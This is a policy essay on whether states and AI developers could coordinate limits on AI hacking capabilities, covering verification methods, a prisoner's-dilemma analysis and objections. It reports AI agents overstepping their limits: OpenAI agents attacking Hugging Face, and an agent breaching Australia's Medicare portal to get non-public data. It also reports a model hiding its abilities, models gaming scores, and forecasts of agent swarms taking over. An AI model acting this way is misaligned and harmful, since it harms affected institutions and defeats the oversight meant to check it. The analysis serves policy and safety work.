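Getting the United States to sign will be difficult. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported, and the G20 works by consensus. His government, as host in 2026, has narrowed the G20's agenda to subjects such as deregulation, energy and new technology, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. The United States and China both signed Britain's Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, but it contained no duties that anyone could check.

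Britain also has no law requiring what it asks of other countries. The government intends to seek international agreement before introducing one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids rules that would soon have to change to match the compact, but it means Britain cannot show other countries that its proposals work in practice. The Straits Times reported that Burnham himself said the world could not wait until the summit.

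Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) describes "Pacing the Frontier", the AI employees' open letter of July 2026, as a petition to the US government. The slowdown described in the letter would be harder to arrange than the Manchester aims. A company can report incidents whatever its rivals do, but if it slows down, it will want proof that they have too. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, also call for urgent work on international law for AI.

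### What an agreement could restrict

A limit on training compute (the number of operations used to train a model) applies before a dangerous model exists, and large training runs need equipment that is hard to hide. But compute is only a rough guide to hacking ability. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^25 a little over two years from now. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would then restrict more and more ordinary projects.

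Mandatory tests measure hacking ability directly. Two governments could agree that no developer may release a model until an institute like AISI has tested it on a cyber range. Inspectors could record a hash of the model's weights, which would later show whether the company had released the model it submitted. Any further training, even to make the model safer, would change the hash, so the model would need a new check.

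Tests can also reveal secrets. A good test of attacks on hardened systems may contain unpublished flaws in those systems, which neither the United States nor China would want to show the other. Each country could test its own models instead and publish the scores, but the other would have to trust those scores. A model might also hide what it can do, as GPT-6 Astra did when OpenAI instructed it to.

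Governments can easily detect when a company breaks a ban on releasing a model's weights, because the weights appear online, but by then nobody can recall the copies. It is much harder for outsiders to detect how a company or an intelligence agency uses a model internally. A treaty that restricted only public releases would keep strong models away from most criminals, but states could go on using their own.

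States could instead put certain targets off limits, such as hospitals, power grids and benefit systems. Such a rule would not require them to reveal anything about their models, and a victim would know when its service had stopped. Proving who was responsible is much harder, and a government can deny any link to a group working for it. Spying on a power grid also looks much like preparing to sabotage it, so whether an intrusion breaks the rule may depend on what the intruder planned to do next.

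An agreement could also oblige companies and states to report any practical attack on a widely used encryption scheme within, say, 30 days. Nobody could prove that they had no attack to report, though someone who had one could prove it by solving a public challenge. Inspectors could not find the work by looking for large data centres either. At $2.50 an hour per chip, the roughly $100,000 spent on the HAWK attack would pay for only about 55 chips for a month.

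Evaluators inside a company might come across an unpublished attack on encryption, and employees might report it if the law protected them. Intelligence agencies will not accept visiting evaluators, because such an attack is among the most valuable things they can own. A duty to disclose such attacks could therefore work for companies long before it works for states.

### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

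The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. The banned Soviet missiles were many metres long and came from known factories, so American inspectors could wait outside a plant at Votkinsk and check any container big enough to hold one.

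Inspectors could watch a company delete a model's weights and still not know whether another copy existed. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized drive, and copying it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes. A copy also looks the same whether or not its owner uses it for attack. Unlike a missile, which has few peaceful uses, the model that an attacker uses to search a government's network for flaws may be the same one that the government's security staff use.

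Missiles also need test flights before anyone can rely on them, and radar and satellites can track those flights. But an AI agent can practise attacks on a simulated network inside a building with no outside connection. AISI ran its hardest simulated network this way, typically for a few hundred dollars an attempt, so even a very large programme of practice attacks would leave few outward signs.

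### What chips and data centres reveal

Hardware is the only part of AI that resembles a missile. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, and training uses many of them. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations would keep 30,000 chips busy for about 96 days and draw roughly 40 megawatts. A company cannot easily conceal a building that uses so much power and gives off so much heat.

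A register of chips would show who had bought them, and the chips could help confirm where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a chip in Shenzhen could not appear to be near a server in Ohio. Someone who extracted the key could defeat the check.

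Checking a chip's location does not show who is using it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. A location check would find the rented chips where they were supposed to be, and only the data centre's customer records would identify the users.

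The American rule of 16 November requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule is an American attempt to hold back China. China has little reason to accept monitoring built on it, because the monitoring data would help Washington enforce its restrictions. A joint system would probably need to monitor American data centres as closely as Chinese ones.

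Inspectors would also want to know whether chips are training a model or answering customers' requests. Traffic inside a data centre can help to tell them apart, because in ordinary training thousands of chips constantly exchange results, while chips answering requests can work in small groups. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish because the model spends much of the time attempting tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers.

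For stronger evidence, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they hold. The developer would give inspectors a record of its training, and they would repeat short stretches of the training to check whether the fingerprints matched. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a company secretly used 2% of its 100,000 chips for a banned run, a random sample of 200 would have a 98% chance of including at least one chip used in that run. The developer would have to let inspectors handle its data and methods under very tight security, and nobody has yet shown that the scheme works across a whole frontier data centre.

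Sampling works only for chips that the inspectors know about. If smugglers supplied 7% of a country's computing, inspectors would never sample those chips, which might be enough for a smaller training run. Inspectors could estimate how many chips were missing from the register by comparing it with factory output, as nuclear inspectors do with uranium.

Even a perfect record of chips would reveal little about the attacks of 2026, because it could not show a single agent at work in a ministry's network, a stolen copy of a model on a few rented machines or a new attack on elliptic curves. It could show that a company had paused a large training run, which the signatories of the employees' letter would need to know about rival companies.

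## The argument for coordinated limits and the objections

People who want developers and governments to limit AI together rely on four premises about hacking and encryption:

1. AI models are quickly getting better at breaking into systems and finding weaknesses in encryption.
2. Attacks on shared infrastructure can do great harm, and the harm crosses borders.
3. Defenders need time to repair software and replace encryption.
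4. No developer or state will hold back for long on its own.

Proponents conclude that developers and states should accept limits together. This conclusion also depends on an assumption that often goes unstated: that such limits would work and would prevent enough harm to outweigh their drawbacks. Most objections to the argument are objections to this assumption.

### Who makes the argument

In the best-known version of the argument, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave two reasons in September for improving AI models more slowly. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He acknowledged that the attack did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the whole internet with a botnet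 (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei wants to start by placing outside evaluators in each company, then set common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He argues that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, companies would spend the time on testing, improving their operations and studying what happens inside their models.

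AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), sent a similar warning on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Straits Times reported that they believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain". They also knew of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems. Burnham had the letter published the next day. He told MPs that the world was at a "tipping point" and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street. His government wants to reach an agreement through the G20.

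Amodei and AISI's directors worry mainly about losing control of AI, and hacking is only part of that worry. The argument from the four premises is narrower, and a person can accept it without believing that AI will soon build itself.

### How well the premises hold up

The evidence that models are getting better at hacking is strong. AISI estimated in February that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, and METR found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, Help Net Security reported. Two British ministers warned businesses in an April letter, *AI cyber threats*, that models were becoming able to do work that used to require rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). Nobody has a comparable measure for cryptanalysis. The attacks on HAWK and AES are a few successes, published without the record of failures needed to calculate a rate.

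It is much less certain whether progress will speed up further. AISI's letter relied partly on figures from the developers, which Inc. Russia summarised. At the start of 2026, the average OpenAI researcher managed agents that did about half an eight-hour day's worth of work each day. Later in the year, the agents did nearly six days' worth. At OpenAI's public prices, the agents would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares, in September. These figures measure how much work the agents do, so ten useless experiments count as much as ten good ones. AISI's directors acknowledged that shortages of chips and training data could slow progress, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results.

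The harm clearly crosses borders. An American company's agent, for example, broke into an Australian government portal. It is harder to show that the harm is large. The NotPetya worm, which Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. Amodei's botnet would do at least twenty times as much. No attack known to have involved AI has done anywhere near as much damage as NotPetya, so for now the case that the harm is large depends on a forecast and on attacks carried out without AI.

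Defenders need time, and ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI as seeing "a critical window to build resilience". How much a delay helps depends on what defenders use it for. A six-week pause gives a typical organisation time to fix an exploited flaw in its firewall, but it makes almost no difference to an encryption change that takes years. A pause also cannot undo the discovery behind the NSA's warning. Developers can use the time too, as OpenAI did in September when it fixed its research environments.

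Two AI companies and the US government have each held back alone, so the claim that nobody will do so is false as usually stated. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model without waiting for anyone. Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In June, the US government restricted the strongest public American models, although this hurt an American company.

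Amodei explains in his November essay how restraint can spread through competition, which he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. This probably works when a company would give up less by adopting the practice than by losing a good researcher. It would be much less effective when adopting the practice could let a rival take the lead, and Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause because of what competitors might do. So the premise holds in a weaker form, which is that developers hold back for weeks or months, and mostly when doing so does them little harm.

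### Why building pays

A simple game shows why holding back is difficult even when everyone would prefer it. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to limit their AI or keep building. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

| | B limits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B limits, A gets 4 by building and 3 by limiting. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and nothing by limiting. So A gets one point more by building, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both build and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both limited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

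Suppose inspectors catch a builder with probability p, and a builder they catch loses s points. Building then loses p × s points on average. Since building was worth one point more than limiting, limiting becomes the better choice when p × s is greater than 1. If s is 3, p has to exceed one third. With a one-in-four chance of detection, a lone builder can expect 4 − 0.75 = 3.25 points, which is still more than the 3 points from limiting. With an even chance, it can expect only 2.5. If s is less than 1, even certain detection doesn't make limiting the better choice.

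False accusations make this harder. If inspectors have a probability q of wrongly accusing a country that is limiting, then (p − q) × s has to exceed 1. If they catch half of all builders but also accuse a quarter of the innocent, a penalty of 3 is too small, because (0.5 − 0.25) × 3 is only 0.75.

A government can impose the penalty on companies, which is a good reason for Amodei to ask for legislation, but no one can reliably fine the United States or China. If the two countries make this choice every year, each can punish the other for cheating by going back to building. A country that cheats then gains one point in the first year and loses two in every later year, provided the other side notices. If the cheating stays hidden for three years, the country gains three points before it loses any.

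The result depends heavily on the payoffs. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes President Trump rejecting a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". If the lone builder gets 10 points instead of 4, cheating on a rival that limits gains it seven points, and a penalty of 3 won't prevent that even if inspectors catch every cheat. A permanent winner would also face no later rounds in which its rival could retaliate.

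Suppose instead that a country racing ahead alone would probably lose control of its own models, so the lone builder's payoff is only 2. Limiting is then the best response to a rival that limits, even without inspectors. Each side still has to trust the other to limit, because building remains the best response to a rival that builds. Much of the disagreement about coordination is therefore about how dangerous the technology is to the country that has it.

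### Whether defenders would lose their tools

Limits can hurt the people they are meant to protect. When Hugging Face tried to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents, the models' safeguards blocked the work, though the attacking agents had worked under no such restrictions. A victim in the middle of an attack has no time to apply for special access. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports that Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to contain the agents.

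This is the best objection to safeguards that judge requests only by their content. Developers can partly answer it by approving defenders in advance, as OpenAI does through Daybreak. Hospitals and town councils would need that approval before an attack, and many will not think to get it. A government could arrange approval for them, for example by giving its national cyber agency a stock of emergency accounts.

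The objection is much weaker against slower development. Defenders would keep every model they already have, and most known flaws remain open because people haven't installed a fix, not because defenders lack a better model. The Hugging Face case suggests that a defender can sometimes manage with a model that is months behind the frontier, though one incident can't show how often.

### Open-weight models and cheating rivals

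Kemi Badenoch, Britain's opposition leader, said in December that "we can't stop the technology from existing", according to LBC. She wants the country to concentrate on protecting itself. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called for lower American barriers for open models, Hindustan Times reported in August. AISI considers open-weight models "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse", as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

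A limit on open-weight models needs nearly every capable developer to take part, because a single release is enough to defeat it. If ten developers could publish a dangerous model and each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back is only 35%. If only the closed American developers slowed down, open-weight developers might catch up, eliminating the lead that gives defenders time.

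The lead is still useful, because defenders can fix a lot of software in a few months. Some attackers also depend on other people's computers. The ARTEX agents that ran on stolen access keys were using a provider's service, and a provider that notices the theft can cut off the key. Even a limit that only the leading companies accept can therefore give defenders some time.

Rivals might also break an agreement in secret. ASPI's *Anthropic cracks quantum-safe maths* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that serial numbers in Chinese filings show a data centre in Shanghai installed Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models. If so, and only American companies slowed down, China would have much the same models and could keep improving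 them.

The game gives a partial answer, since inspectors only have to catch enough cheats, with a large enough penalty. The Shanghai chips show that outsiders sometimes discover violations, but nobody knows how many they miss, so this case is weak evidence about whether p is above one third. Theft is a stronger reason to be cautious about the order of steps. A developer that can't protect its weights can't limit who uses them, and Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models. That law would not depend on China's consent.

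### States that want the capabilities for themselves

Even honest governments may not want limits. An undisclosed attack on elliptic-curve cryptography would be very valuable to an intelligence agency, and a model that finds zero-days is useful to any military. Trump has made winning the AI race with China a top priority, and he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, the Associated Press reported. A government with these aims has little reason to accept limits, and its agencies would be the hardest users to inspect.

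Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, thinks states will want an agreement out of self-interest. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he says each country wants the others to follow some rules, which is how they came to manage nuclear risks. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit weapons that both badly wanted, but they kept thousands of them. The nuclear comparison supports modest agreements under which governments keep their own tools but stop criminals from getting the same ones. It supports a ban on what intelligence agencies do in secret much less strongly.

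American policy could also change. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. After the November elections the Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 seats in the House. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican members of the House. That is possible for a popular measure such as incident reporting, but a general limit on the speed of AI development would be much harder to pass.

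### Companies that gain from restricting rivals

The proposal to slow down comes from Anthropic, one of the two companies that lead the field, and a limit that held every company at its current level would preserve that lead. Safety rules can also cost a start-up far more, relative to its size, than they cost Anthropic. Alberto notes that some readers took the September essay for a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. In China, the Global Times called it an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

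Amodei's words give the critics some support. He promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". To Beijing or a smaller company, protecting these advantages can look like the purpose of the plan. He also acknowledged that some of the coordination is legally difficult, no doubt because competition law exists partly to stop leading companies from agreeing to hold back together.

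A claim can be true whatever the motive for making it, and Alberto takes Amodei's worries at face value. More than 1,250 researchers and executives, including many from rival companies, have signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, although those who own shares in their employers also stand to gain. The details of a rule are better evidence of who benefits from it than the motives of its supporters. Requiring outside tests for only the few most capable models would put most of the cost on the leading companies, while requiring every developer to have an expensive licence would help those companies. A government is less likely to end up protecting the companies it regulates if it sets the limit itself and hears from small developers first.

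Companies can also choose which outside scrutiny to accept. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute that tests frontier models, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but the case shows why voluntary access is a poor substitute for a legal right to test.

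### Whether the threat is overstated

Sceptics have several arguments. The RSA rumour was false, and the lattice attack is real but useless in practice. Cryptographer Matthew Green called the AES result modest, and fellow cryptographer Vadim Lyubashevsky warned against hasty reactions. Ordinary security work would have prevented most of the real intrusions, and AISI's simulated networks had no human defenders. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and he cited Meta's delay of Muse as an example of a company managing by itself.

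The cryptographers' doubts concern particular results in their own field. They are good reasons not to treat every announcement about encryption as an emergency, and they weaken any case for slowing AI that depends on encryption collapsing. But a false rumour doesn't show that there are no real weaknesses to find. Within days of the rumour, a British official confirmed a different discovery, and the attack on HAWK ended that scheme's candidacy.

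The objection is weaker for hacking. Poor security explains most of the successful attacks, but these weaknesses existed before 2026, and agents now let an attacker try them on thousands of organisations at once. Even if Amodei's botnet is only 5% likely and would do $300 billion of damage, the expected loss is $15 billion, more than NotPetya caused. That would justify spending billions on prevention, but not every possible limit, because slower AI also means slower progress in medicine and other fields, and that loss could easily be larger.

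### Narrow limits and a general slowdown

A narrow limit restricts one dangerous use or requires one precaution, while a general slowdown holds back the models themselves. The incidents of 2026 do not all support the same remedy.

| Measure | Case that supports it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted cyber functions | Criminals who used Claude Code | Open-weight models and developers' internal agents |
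| Duty to disclose incidents | Breach of Australia's Medicare portal | Incidents the developer has not noticed |
| Protected targets | Attack on Britain's benefits system | Attackers whom nobody can identify |
| General slowdown | Attack on Hugging Face | Models that already exist |

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, thinks that research will not slow down but companies can withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would help against criminals who rely on commercial models, but it would not have prevented the incidents involving Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, because the agents responsible were running inside OpenAI. Internal agents need strong isolation and live monitoring even if the model is never released.

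The Medicare breach is the best argument for a duty to disclose. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents released in the Australian parliament. On 19 June an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and turned to Medicare's statistics portal. It got in and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but did not email the Australian agency until 10 September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

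The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have saved nearly four weeks. It could not have shortened the time OpenAI took to find the breach, which was up to 54 days, so developers would also need a duty to monitor their agents. Governments would need a staffed contact point for these reports.

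Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. These organisations are usually the victims. A similar duty for AI developers would give the victims information that they often cannot collect themselves. One country can also introduce such a duty without waiting for the others. Australia would benefit from prompt warnings even if China adopted no such rule, so disclosure largely avoids the trap in the game.

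Protected targets have the opposite problem, because a promise not to attack them is hard to enforce. Developers could still build part of the promise into their own agents. For example, they could let agents read public pages on government websites but block anything that looks like an attempt to log in or run commands. Such a block might have stopped the agent at the Medicare portal without preventing its research.

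The case for a general slowdown rests on dangers that nobody has listed yet. A narrow rule has to name what it restricts, and OpenAI's definition of a Critical model, for example, does not cover a new attack on encryption. AISI's directors also warn that if models produce more code and experiments than people can review, companies will have to let other models check the work, and mistakes could pass into the next generation of models. Restricting the finished model's hacking functions would not prevent that.

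Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, goes furthest, warning that an uncontrolled swarm could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027 and might succeed. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He would probably slow down now, until developers and governments have the security and rules they would need to stop in an emergency. His evidence is that models trained to get high scores increasingly cheat, and that punishing them sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. The cheating is well documented, but an attempt to overthrow a government is still a prediction. The incidents of 2026 make it more plausible but come nowhere near proving it.

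Developers could gain the time Amodei wants without slowing down drastically. Suppose a dangerous level of hacking ability is six doublings away. If each doubling takes 4.7 months, models would reach that level in about 28 months. To delay this by a year, developers would have to stretch each doubling to 6.7 months, or advance about 30% more slowly. A two-year delay would require 8.7 months per doubling, close to the pace that AISI estimated in November 2025.

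Nobody yet knows how to set such a speed or keep to it, because a company cannot choose in advance how capable its next model will be. Information Age reported that the signatories of the employees' letter asked for the option to slow down and said the tools for it did not exist. Until those tools exist, the evidence favours starting with disclosure duties and secure testing, which would have helped in real cases and do not require rivals' consent. It also favours starting now to build ways to check a slowdown, because whether an agreement can last will depend on the chance of catching cheats.
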